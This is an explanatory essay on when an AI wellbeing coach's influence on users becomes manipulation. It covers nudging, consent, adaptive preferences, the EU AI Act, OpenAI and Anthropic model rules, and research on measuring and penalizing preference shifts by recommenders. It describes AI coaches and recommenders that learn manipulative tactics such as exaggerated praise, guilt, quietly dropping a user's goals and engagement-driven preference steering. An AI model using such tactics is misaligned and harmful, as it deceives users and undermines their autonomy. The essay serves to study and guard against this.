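| Reminder | Switches on a bedtime reminder, which the user can turn off | The user leaves it on and sleeps longer |
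| Image | Shows a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung | The smoker quits |
| Praise | Calls a beginner's slow run outstanding | The beginner keeps exercising |
| Guilt | Tells a parent that the children will feel let down if the parent skips the gym again | The parent goes, and gets fit |
| Ambition | Steers a 45-year-old away from hoping to dance professionally, by dropping the subject and praising other plans | The user stops wanting it and is happier |

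If all six people end up better off, the benefit criterion allows everything in the table. They signed up for help with their health or happiness, but nobody discussed the coach's methods with them.

Yet the last three cases are manipulation under the first section's working definition, which covers influence that is covert or exploits weaknesses in judgement. The runner keeps going because of a false belief about the run. The coach has learned that this parent gives in to guilt. The would-be dancer doesn't know that the coach is avoiding the subject on purpose.

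Influence can also do harm without being manipulative. Suppose the coach gives the nurse honest, accurate information about teaching, and the nurse retrains as a teacher and hates it.

Like any judgement of harm, the criterion also requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can make that comparison before the coach acts. In practice, the criterion allows whatever the coach or its designers predict will help.

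### What the rival criteria allow

Philosophers and behavioural scientists have proposed several other tests. The table applies them to the six cases. A dash means the test doesn't apply because the person's values stay the same.

| Influence is acceptable if … | Argument | Reminder | Image | Praise | Guilt | Ambition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| it leaves people better off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
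| it leaves them better off as they judge it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| it doesn't bypass their reasoning | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | No |
| it would still work if they knew about it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| they have agreed to this kind of influence | Yes | If asked | If asked | If asked | If asked | If asked |
| they direct any change in their own values | – | – | – | – | – | No |

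Some of these verdicts are debatable. On Klenk's indifference view, even the argument could count as manipulation if the coach chose it only because arguments work on this user.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized nudging in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge is a feature of how someone presents a choice that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. The bedtime reminder is a typical example. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves", which here means by the user's standards rather than the company's.

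In a 2018 comment on this phrase, Sunstein sorted nudges into three groups. Some help people get what they already clearly want, as a map does. Others help people with a self-control problem they recognize in themselves, which probably covers the smoker. The test gives no single answer for the third group, where people would be content with the results of two or more different nudges, or where the nudge itself creates the preference by which they later judge it.

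The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein examined this difficulty in a 2019 paper on transformative experiences, which change what a person values. People nudged into such an experience may approve of the nudge only because it changed their values. The would-be dancer objects beforehand and approves afterwards, so the verdict depends on when one asks. The unambiguous desirability test from the previous section would rule the change out, because it requires the user to approve both before and after.

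The test also allows the praise and the guilt if people judge only the outcome. The runner might be glad to be fit and still resent being fooled. A company could ask users to judge the method too, but it would have to tell them what the method was.

### Bypassing reason

Many philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong because it gets around a person's ability to reason. On this view, the coach should influence people by giving them reasons. The praise fails this standard because it offers a falsehood instead of a reason. The guilt-inducing message also fails if the coach chose it because this parent can't resist guilt, whatever the children actually feel.

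Other cases are less clear. A default works partly through inertia, which isn't reasoning, but a reminder also brings to mind something the user already cares about. The photograph works through fear, but a smoker has good reason to fear lung disease, and a calm table of mortality rates may convey the danger less accurately. If every appeal to emotion counted as bypassing reason, a coach wouldn't be allowed to sound pleased when a user gets a job. In their paper on characterizing manipulation, Carroll and colleagues note a similar problem with a definition by Kenton and colleagues. The definition includes bypassed deliberation, so it might wrongly count a story that plays on the reader's emotions as manipulation.

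A better version of the test is whether the emotion fits the facts. The photograph passes if it shows what smoking commonly does, and fails if it presents a rare complication as the usual result. The message about the children passes if they have been looking forward to their parent getting fit and the coach has some evidence for this. How the coach came to choose the message would still matter. Carroll and colleagues mention the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only be determined to reach an aim and reckless about the means, a description that fits a coach trained only on a score rather well.

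### Openness

Another common test is whether the influence would still be acceptable if people knew about it. Thaler and Sunstein adopt the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, which rules out nudges that an institution would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. In a 2009 essay on the ethics of nudging, the philosopher Luc Bovens argues that announcing a general practice is not enough, and that a watchful person should be able to spot each instance of it.

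An AI running coach might exaggerate its praise to keep a runner going. The company could say in its terms of service that the coach "uses motivational language", which might satisfy a weak publicity principle, but the runner still couldn't tell which compliments to believe. If the coach added "I'm exaggerating to keep you going" each time, the praise would mostly stop motivating the runner.

Openness is a good test for lies and hidden omissions but a poor one for pressure, because guilt can work on people who know exactly what is happening. Defaults can also work after they are disclosed. Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) told people filling in instructions about end-of-life care that the form had a default chosen to influence them, and the default still had much of its effect. This result counts in favour of defaults if people accepted the influence, but against relying on disclosure if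 they were unable to resist it.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, agree with the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar that people can be manipulated even when they are aware of it and know how it works. In their view, whether an influence is acceptable depends on whether the person has permitted it.

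### Consent through meta-preferences

People have preferences about their own preferences. Ashton and Franklin set out four combinations.

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Glad to feel this way | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Wishes to feel otherwise | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Enjoying trashy films is a guilty pleasure for someone who wishes they didn't enjoy them. A person can also have a guilty hatred, such as hating exercise and disliking that about themselves, and would probably welcome a coach that changed it. A recommender that goes only by clicks can't distinguish a guilty pleasure from one the user approves of having.

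Two further kinds of preference matter more for judging influence. The first concerns which preferences a person wants to have in future. For example, one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. The second, which they call preference-change preferences, concerns how a person's preferences change. People generally welcome changes they start themselves by learning or trying things, and object to changes somebody else engineers without their permission.

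Ashton and Franklin use this to criticize technical remedies that penalize a recommender for shifting preferences "unnaturally" or stop it from using preferences as a means to reward. Some users like the shift, and causal analysis can show that the recommender caused a change but not whether the user welcomed it. Ashton and Franklin propose preference-change consent, in which the system predicts how a recommendation would change a user and asks permission before showing it. Film ratings are a rough precedent, though they describe what a film contains rather than how it will affect the viewer. The system could also show users what it believes they like. A user told "you seem to like 1970s musicals" could reply that this was a phase, and the system would then treat those clicks as an anomaly.

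Consent is the most flexible test in the table because it lets users choose different kinds of coaching. If a runner says "lay it on thick, I need it", generous praise is no longer a trick. Consent can also permit influence that the openness test would rule out, since the runner can agree to exaggeration in general without being told about each instance. The would-be dancer could likewise ask for help letting go.

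Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a weakness in this approach, which is that a system could change the meta-preferences first and then change the preferences with permission. Nobody knew how easy this would be. They cite evidence that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant changes what people want for lunch but not whether they want to be healthy, while a chronic illness may change both. But a coach that talks to someone every day for a year has far more opportunity to change their meta-preferences than a restaurant does. The company could record what the user agreed to before coaching began and return to it later, though this risks the lock-in described in the previous section.

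Asking well is also difficult. Most tired people will agree if the coach asks, "Would you like me to help you feel at peace with where you are?" The nurse would need to be told that this might mean no longer wanting to teach. As with surveys, someone other than the coach should write the question.

### When giving up is reasonable

The ambition case is the hardest of the six because giving up can be wise. The philosopher Jon Elster describes the problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms in response to what is possible for them. Elster objects to the kind that forms unconsciously, "behind the back" of the person, to reduce the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. He contrasts it with character planning, where people deliberately shape their desires to suit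 their situation. Planners tend to raise their opinion of what they can have instead of belittling what they can't, as the fox does.

Elster worries about using satisfaction as a measure, because if people stop wanting whatever they can't get, a society or a coach can score well by leaving them with very little. He also suggests a way to distinguish adaptation from learning. What people learn by experience usually stays with them, while an adapted preference tends to revert when the option becomes available again. If a dance company offered the 45-year-old a place and the old longing came straight back, the contentment was probably adaptive.

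Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational. Everyone's preferences depend to some extent on what is available, and someone who stops longing for an impossible career and comes to love a possible one has made no mistake. Bruckner's test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. This seems right for people who adapt by themselves. Reflection is a weaker check when an AI coach is involved, because the coach may also have shaped the standards the person uses to judge the preference. The test improves if the user first learns how the preference came about, including which subjects the coach stopped discussing and why.

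The nurse's case differs from the dancer's because the nurse can become a teacher. Adjusting to a real limit may be wise, but a coach that makes the nurse give up on teaching creates a limit that didn't exist. Training on satisfaction rewards a coach for treating an ambition as hopeless whenever giving it up would raise the score, whether or not the ambition is achievable.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a more quantitative approach. He asks how people should make decisions that will change what they value, such as whether to have a child. He proposes giving some weight to the values of one's past, present and future selves, and choosing the option with the highest weighted total. His later paper, *Nudging for Changing Selves*, applies the same idea to the difficulty Paul and Sunstein raised.

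A simplified version works with the invented ratings from the previous section, where two versions of the nurse rated four weeks of coaching. If the nurse who wants to teach gets weight w and the nurse who no longer does gets 1 − w, the totals are

help with the application: 26w + 18(1 − w)

advice on sleep: 22w + 26(1 − w)

talking the nurse out of teaching: 12w + 32(1 − w)

Talking the nurse out of teaching ranks first if w is below 0.375, sleep advice ranks first if w is between 0.375 and two thirds, and help with the application ranks first if w is higher. The method makes the disagreement precise but doesn't settle it, because the ranking depends on w. Pettigrew leaves people a good deal of freedom in how they weigh their own selves. Choosing w for users is quite different, and a company that does so has a commercial interest in the answer.

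Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* focuses instead on how a person's values change. Ammann argues that human values are malleable, and that some ways of changing them are legitimate and others aren't. A change is more legitimate, on this account, the more the person determines it and stays able to question it and change course. The account draws partly on the philosopher Agnes Callard's work on aspiration, in which a person works towards valuing something they don't fully value yet, like a student who takes a music class hoping to come to love the music.

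By this standard the dancer could legitimately give up dancing, even with a lot of help from the coach. The coach could say that almost nobody starts a professional career at 45, ask what dancing means to the user, and suggest a few months of amateur performances. The user might end up with the same preferences as in the table. The original version was illegitimate because the user never had a chance to object. "Determines" is a matter of degree, and Ammann's account has no threshold for it, but a company could still apply the idea by having the coach keep a list, visible to the user, of goals it has stopped mentioning, with a button to bring them back.

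### The case for beneficial nudging, and the reply from autonomy

The best argument for nudging starts from the fact that somebody has to decide whether the bedtime reminder is on or off by default, just as a canteen has to put some dish first in the line. Since the arrangement will influence people either way, Thaler and Sunstein argue, it may as well influence them for the better. People also make choices they regret, often in predictable ways, and a nudge leaves them free to choose otherwise. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donor forms as a possible case of beneficial manipulation. The default strongly affects how many people register because changing it takes effort.

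Refusing to nudge users also harms some of them. If the company forbids its exercise app from exaggerating praise, some beginners will quit when they would otherwise have kept going, and a few may die sooner. Friends and football coaches often exaggerate, and few people think this is wrong. It would be odd to hold an app to a stricter standard than a kind friend just because it is an app.

Defenders of autonomy can accept most of this in the case of the reminder. But the argument that influence is unavoidable applies to little besides defaults. The coach has to say something after the run, but it can say something true. Carroll and colleagues add that even beneficial manipulation may count as harmful, because it overrides people's autonomy or their deliberation. The runner also bases later decisions on the praise, and might enter a race that is much too long. Once users learn that the coach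 exaggerates, its honest praise is worth less to them.

Someone who cares only about benefit could count these as drawbacks and still conclude that a particular lie would benefit the user overall. But that person should also worry that a coach can only estimate benefit, and will tend to choose the tactics whose benefit it overestimates. Suppose it considers ten manipulative tactics that do nothing for the user, and its estimates of their benefit have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. The tactic with the highest estimate will appear to help by about 1.5 points on average. If the company allows manipulation whenever the estimated benefit is above one point, at least one useless tactic will be allowed 82% of the time.

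Honest methods suffer from the same errors, but the user can notice a bad argument. Manipulation removes this check, and it may also distort the survey that the company would use to catch the mistake. A friend who exaggerates knows the runner, does it only a few times and stops if it goes wrong, while an AI coach may exaggerate to a million people because doing so raised its score in training.

It makes sense for a company that offers an AI wellbeing coach to rule out some methods of influence first, then choose among the rest by how much they benefit the user. The company would exclude lies, hidden omissions and appeals to emotions that don't fit the facts, unless a user has knowingly asked for them. This gives up some real benefits, and a different balance may be right in medicine or addiction treatment, where the benefits are large and well measured.

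### What the EU AI Act bans

European law comes closest to the benefit criterion. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, in force for prohibited practices since February 2025, bans an AI system only if all of the following hold:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
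3. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others.

A related ban, with the same harm condition, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on these bans. Under the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot may, for example, use subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits such as giving up smoking, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort of quitting. But a wellbeing chatbot that pushes vulnerable users into dangerous amounts of exercise is banned if significant harm is likely, even if its provider meant only to help.

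The guidelines also state that a system can learn manipulative techniques nobody intended, including by gaming human feedback during training. Without that statement, the word "purposefully" in the Act might seem to excuse any manipulation a coach learns from its reward.

The harm condition probably doesn't cover slow preference shifts. The Act's recitals include harm that builds up over time, but the harms they describe are important effects on health or finances. A nurse who has contentedly stopped wanting to teach is in good health and still has a salary. A regulator would have to show that the nurse would otherwise have become a teacher and been better off, the same comparison that made the benefit criterion so hard to apply.

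### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Companies that build on a large developer's model also inherit that developer's rules. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a revision of its Model Spec, its public description of intended model behaviour, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

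OpenAI's revised Model Spec almost directly addresses the temptation to serve a user's predicted future self. Passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warn equally against optimizing for immediate approval and against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. If someone is about to send an angry email they may regret, it can raise the point. But it shouldn't treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. This accepts part of the "as judged by themselves" test but doesn't let the model do the judging. OpenAI had taken a similar position in March 2026, when it wrote that benefiting humanity was the company's goal and not one it wanted models to pursue on their own.

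An earlier edition, which OpenAI (2025) published in October, barred the model from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and listed psychological manipulation and selective omission as forms of steering. It also ruled out white lies meant to make people feel better. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, and the model must not promise that she will. Developers and users could override the honesty rules with explicit instructions, so a coaching company could have asked for exaggerated praise, subject to OpenAI's usage policies.

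Mowshowitz finds the new edition similar to the old one in practice, with the same red lines, and reports that explicit instructions can still override rules at the user level. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email illustrates this, since almost everyone would want that warning. A harder case is how often a coach should remind a contented nurse about teaching, which the Spec's general principles don't settle.

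Anthropic's rules for Claude rely more on the tests of reason and openness. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported that Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic. Claude shouldn't flatter people or foster reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, or tell white lies, even kind ones. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, it should take that as a warning sign.

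The table shows how the three texts would most plausibly apply to the six cases.

| Case | EU AI Act | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reminder | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Image | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if accurate and relevant |
| Praise | Allowed | Not by default | Not allowed |
| Guilt | Allowed | Probably not | Only if true and relevant |
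| Ambition | Probably allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

A coach that lies to keep people running is therefore probably legal in Europe, but it goes against the rules both developers have written for their models.

Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution. Anthropic also prefers judgement to strict rules, which makes Claude's behaviour somewhat harder for outsiders to predict and evaluate. If a coaching company trains such a model further on its Sunday score, it also rewards the model for breaking these rules whenever doing so raises the score.

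## Predicting preference shifts before release and penalizing them

Besides writing rules, the company could try to predict before release how the coach would change what users want, and penalize it for those changes. In a 2022 paper on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues propose a way to do both. They use records of how people behaved under older recommenders to simulate the same people under a new one, then compare the predicted preferences with changes they are willing to trust.

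### Simulating the same users under a new policy

The method describes a person's preferences as a vector u, which is a list of numbers, and each item as a vector x of the same length. If the two numbers stand for sport and politics, a pure sports video is (1, 0), and someone who much prefers sport might be (0.9, 0.1). To get the engagement value of an item, multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

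u · x = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

A recommender has only a record of the slates it showed (a slate is a list of items) and what the person chose from each. To get from choices to preferences, Carroll and colleagues assume that people choose according to a standard model from economics, the conditional logit:

probability of choosing x ∝ (share of x in the slate) × e^(β u · x)

Here β measures how consistently someone's choices follow their preferences. If half the slate is sport and half is politics, the person above picks sport 69% of the time when β is 1 and 96% of the time when β is 4.

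The prediction then works as follows.

1. A neural network takes in a user's past slates and choices, and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences.
2. The choice model turns this distribution into probabilities for the next choice. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices in the records, so nobody has to measure preferences directly.
3. To try out a new policy, the designers take a user's record and let the new policy pick the next slate.
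4. They draw a choice from the predicted probabilities, add it to the record as if it had happened, and return to step 3.
5. They run many such simulated futures and average the predicted preferences at each step.

The older recommender may already have changed the preferences of the users in the records. Two further networks correct for this. One infers a user's initial preferences from their later behaviour. The other uses those initial preferences to estimate what the user would want now if they had faced a different policy from the start.

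Earlier simulations assumed the whole process by which preferences change, whereas this method assumes only how preferences lead to choices. In the tests, a moderately wrong choice model did little damage, and it predicted choices less accurately, which a company can check. But different preferences can lead to the same choices, and then the data can't show which preferences a user has. This would be a serious problem for the coach, since a network could predict every Sunday score correctly and still attribute higher scores to a better life when the user had only lowered their standards.

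### Safe shifts

A company can't tell whether a change in its users is bad just by predicting it. Since nobody has a complete list of bad changes, Carroll and colleagues start from a short list of changes they trust, called safe shifts, and treat large departures from them as suspect. They try two versions of this approach.

The initial-preference baseline trusts only no change at all. They call it very crude, because people also change by themselves.

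The other version, natural preference shifts, is how a user's preferences would develop if the recommender picked items at random. Ideally, the baseline would be how tastes would develop in someone who knew about all the available content and had full control over their own preferences. No data on such people exist, so the method uses random slates, which at least remove the recommender's ability to steer. This is one choice of inaction baseline, and it differs from having no recommender, since a random feed also exposes people to things they would never have looked for.

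### The distance and the penalty

The distance between induced and safe preferences is the expected engagement of the chosen items under the induced preferences, minus their engagement under the safe ones, summed over time:

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ(induced) − xₜ · uₜ(safe) ]

Suppose a policy shows the sports video (1, 0) at every step. The user's preferences are now (0.9, 0.1), whereas under the random recommender they would have been (0.5, 0.5). The distance between the two is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 per step, or 4 over ten steps, and total engagement is 9. A second policy gets less engagement but changes the user less.

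| | Engagement | Distance | Engagement under safe preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Second policy | 7 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

If the company subtracts the distance multiplied by a penalty weight ν, the policies tie when 9 − 4ν = 7 − 0.5ν, so ν is about 0.57. The first policy wins at lower weights, and the second wins at higher ones.

The paper's training objective looks different but comes to the same thing. It adds up engagement under the different sets of preferences instead of subtracting distances. With one baseline,

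engagement − ν × D = (1 − ν) × engagement + ν × engagement under safe preferences

Dividing by 1 − ν leaves engagement plus ν′ times safe engagement, where ν′ = ν/(1 − ν). The tie at ν = 0.57 becomes a tie at ν′ = 1.33, where both policies score about 15.7. Carroll and colleagues used both baselines in their experiments and weighted all three terms equally, which amounts to a penalty of one third on each distance. If both baselines gave the figures in the table, the second policy would score 20 and the first 19.

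Writing the objective this way also shows why ν should not exceed 1. At ν = 1, the user's current preferences drop out and only the safe ones count. With the random recommender as the baseline, this is the natural-shift objective discussed earlier. Above 1, the system would get more reward for showing people things they have come to dislike.

"Distance" is a slightly misleading name, because the measure can be negative. This happens when people like the items they get less than they would have under safe preferences. The measure also ignores any change that doesn't affect how much they like those items. If a feed of pure sport makes someone hate politics but doesn't change their love of sport, the distance is zero.

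The same arithmetic applies to the coach. In the invented scores used earlier, talking the nurse out of teaching earned 29 points over four weeks, 9 of which came from the nurse's fading ambition. Pressing the nurse to apply for teacher training earned 26. If pressing didn't divert the nurse's preferences from their natural course, any penalty weight above one third would make pressing the better policy.

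### What the simulation found

Nobody can check estimated preferences against real people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle, and users engaged more with items whose directions were closer to their preferences. At each step, users' preferences tended to shift towards ones they expected the feed to satisfy, and they expected future feeds to look like the current one.

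The researchers gave the recommender an incentive to manipulate users by making their choices more consistent when their preferences were near 80°, and much more so near 270°. People who choose consistently pick what they like best more often, so engagement was higher near those angles. All users started near 130°, and with random recommendations they mostly drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to maximize long-term engagement drove them towards 270°, on the other side of the circle. A myopic recommender, which counted only engagement at the current step, pushed them the same way but less strongly.

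The table gives the average totals for 1,000 simulated interactions of each kind. The sums differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.

| Recommender | Engagement | Under initial preferences | Under natural shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

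Measured by the sum, the RL recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than RL with the penalty. The penalized recommender's win was expected, because it was trained to maximize the sum. The comparison between the other two is more informative, because neither was trained on the sum, and the RL recommender, which shifted users' preferences further, scored lower.

The penalty reduced the RL recommender's engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree. The penalized recommender also had lower engagement than the ordinary myopic recommender.

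These figures come from training and scoring the recommenders with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. A real company would have to rely on the learned network for both steps. When the researchers did so, the ranking of the penalized and unpenalized recommenders did not change, but the scores became less trustworthy.

| RL recommender trained on the learned network | Estimated sum | True sum |
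|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| With penalty | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The network's estimate was nearly correct for the penalized recommender but more than twice the true score for the manipulative one, probably because a strongly manipulative policy puts users in situations that the old records seldom cover. If so, the estimates will tend to be least accurate where a company most needs them, and it would be safer to use them to compare policies than to release any policy that scores above a fixed threshold.

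The study made many other simplifications. The network learned from 7,500 records of ten steps each, half of them from a policy close to the random one it later had to predict. The recommender had only six slates to choose from, users had to pick something every time, and the method was given the correct choice model. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which might take far more data to capture, and that not every real setting will lead an RL system to manipulate users.

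### A distance can't tell help from harm

A physiotherapy app might get a user to enjoy exercise, raising that preference from 0.5 to 0.9 over ten sessions, while a betting app does the same for gambling. If neither change would have happened naturally, both apps have a distance of 4 and receive the same penalty. The distance measures how much more people like what they get than they otherwise would have, and good therapy and teaching often have this effect.

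Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will penalize some harmless policies. They respond that safe shifts define a trust region, a deliberately cautious zone within which they expect that "things shouldn't go too bad". A shift outside the zone deserves a closer look but isn't necessarily harmful.

I find it hard to fault this reply when the distance serves as a warning before release.

 

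A team can examine a flagged shift, decide that it is physiotherapy and not gambling, and release the app. The reply is weaker when the distance is a training penalty, because nobody reviews the shifts and training steers the system away from helping. People use a wellbeing coach because they want to change, and much of its best work may therefore lie outside the trust region.

The company could widen the region of safe shifts by adding changes that users have asked for, but the paper's formula could still penalize those changes because it averages over the safe shifts. Suppose the list for the physiotherapy app contains two equally weighted possibilities, that enjoyment of exercise stays at 0.5 and that it rises to 0.9. The average is 0.7, so the app is still penalized 0.2 per session for raising enjoyment to 0.9, even though that change is on the list. Measuring the distance to the nearest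 safe shift would reduce the penalty to zero. With either method, someone has to decide, without guidance from the formula, that learning to love exercise belongs on the list and learning to love gambling doesn't.

Kanwal and Tran prefer limits to penalties, including limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. Enough extra engagement can outweigh the penalty for any shift. In the example above, a limit of 1 on the distance would rule out the first policy however much engagement it got. But like a penalty, a limit doesn't distinguish between the two apps. Some of the training methods in the next section try to remove the incentive to change users without penalizing change.

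### How people change affects what counts as natural

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), Curmei, Haupt and colleagues argue that simulated users should change in ways psychologists have observed in real people. They turn three well-known effects into equations and simulate each one.

| Effect | How preferences change | What happened in simulation |
|---|---|---|
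| Mere exposure | They move towards whatever the person sees | Showing the same item repeatedly made tastes converge on it |
| Operant conditioning | They move towards items that are better than expected and away from worse ones | Interest built up, collapsed into boredom and started again |
| Hedonic adaptation | They return to a fixed baseline | Tastes settled at the baseline whatever the recommender did |

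These differences matter for natural preference shifts. Under mere exposure, each item moves a user's preferences a fraction γ of the way towards it:

next preferences = (1 − γ) × current preferences + γ × item

If random items average out to zero, a user's original taste shrinks by the fraction γ with each item. With γ = 0.1, the value in the simulations, only 35% of it is left on average after ten items. A jazz lover's "natural" preferences are then the ones left after a random feed has mostly worn away the love of jazz, and a recommender that preserved that love would be penalized. Under pure hedonic adaptation, by contrast, everyone ends up at the same baseline with any recommender, so the distance from "natural" preferences shrinks to zero in the long run.

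Curmei and colleagues also criticize an earlier version of the work by Carroll and colleagues for basing its simulated users on an economic theory of how people choose their preferences without discussing whether the theory applies to recommendations. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it affects the method less, since the network is supposed to learn from data how people's preferences change.

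Ordinary metrics may not reveal that a recommender is shifting users' preferences. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that kept pushing users' tastes in whatever direction those tastes had last moved. It beat a standard recommender on both engagement and variety, because users whose tastes keep moving consume a wider range of things. The researchers did not test any of their models on a real recommender.

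### Evidence from real ratings

*Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019), by Rakova and Chowdhury, introduced Barrier-to-Exit, a measure of preference change that can be calculated from ratings alone. It estimates how much effort it takes people to show a recommender that their tastes have changed. Rakova and Chowdhury demonstrated it on MovieLens, a non-commercial film site run by the University of Minnesota.

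Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied Barrier-to-Exit to Amazon, which has more commercial reason to keep people's tastes fixed. For each user and book category, the measure combines the user's ratings with how well each book fits the category, and uses recent history to calculate the user's normal range of interest. When someone's interest in thrillers, for example, goes from above that range to below it, Barrier-to-Exit adds up the interest they showed in between. A large total means the person gave many in-between signals before the change registered.

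The dataset held about 51 million ratings by 15 million people from 1998 to 2018. Barrier-to-Exit rose significantly over the period, even after adjusting for how many books people rated. But the measure applied only to the 50,626 users who had enough ratings and whose tastes changed enough, so it leaves out anyone who found it too hard to change at all. Rystrøm also had no record of what Amazon recommended and no comparison group without recommendations. The trend is consistent with Amazon making tastes harder to change, but changes in its customers or books could also have produced it.

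Estimating natural shifts properly would take data on what people want when nobody recommends anything. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes a field experiment on MovieLens in which researchers randomized recommendations and asked people what they expected of films before watching them. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) released data of this kind in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* so that others can study the choices people make without recommendations. They warn that respondents are not typical and that the answers cover only some of the films. Expectations about a film are also much easier to ask about than a wish to become a teacher.

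### Predicting what a conversation will change

Since 2025, researchers have tried to predict how language models affect people, sometimes by using other language models as stand-ins for users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users browsed a film site that recommended only action and horror. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate those genres higher and genres very different from them lower. This resembles the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often, but the language model may only be reproducing descriptions of human behavior in its training data.

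*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) paired each human participant with a language model given the participant's background, answers to personality questions and initial opinion. Both read the same comments on a topic and then gave their opinion again. On average, the people moved slightly towards more balanced positions, and the models struggled to reproduce these shifts. A company that tested its coach only on simulated nurses could get a misleading forecast.

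In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models predict belief shifts in real conversations. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice and rate a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In some conversations the model had a hidden goal, either harmful, such as making the user dependent on it, or well-meant. Other language models then predicted how far each person's belief had moved. Their predictions correlated with the real shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, which accounts for 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models consistently overestimated the shifts and others underestimated them. Tools for detecting manipulative tactics did no better, since their scores didn't track the size of the shifts.

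That is some predictive power, but too little to set a fair penalty for one user. It may be more useful for comparing two versions of a coach over thousands of users, where individual errors partly cancel out. Consistent over- or underestimation would not cancel out, and could favour the wrong version if it affected one version more than the other.

Timing also makes prediction harder, because a preference shift can fade before the date being forecast. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any values. The others read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. The chatbot group then gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard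 deviations. By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had shrunk to almost nothing. A forecast of the nurse's preferences a month ahead would miss a shift like this, even if the nurse had turned down a training place while it lasted. Studies often measure attitude change only once, at the end, a problem that *Talk2AI* (2026) addresses with a dataset of persuasive conversations that follows people over time.

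All these studies measure how far people's preferences move. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tries to judge whether they move in a good direction. It replaces the random recommender with a better point of comparison, the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses policies in small groups. The resulting changes of opinion serve as a kind of safe shift, which people can accept whatever the result because they trust the process.

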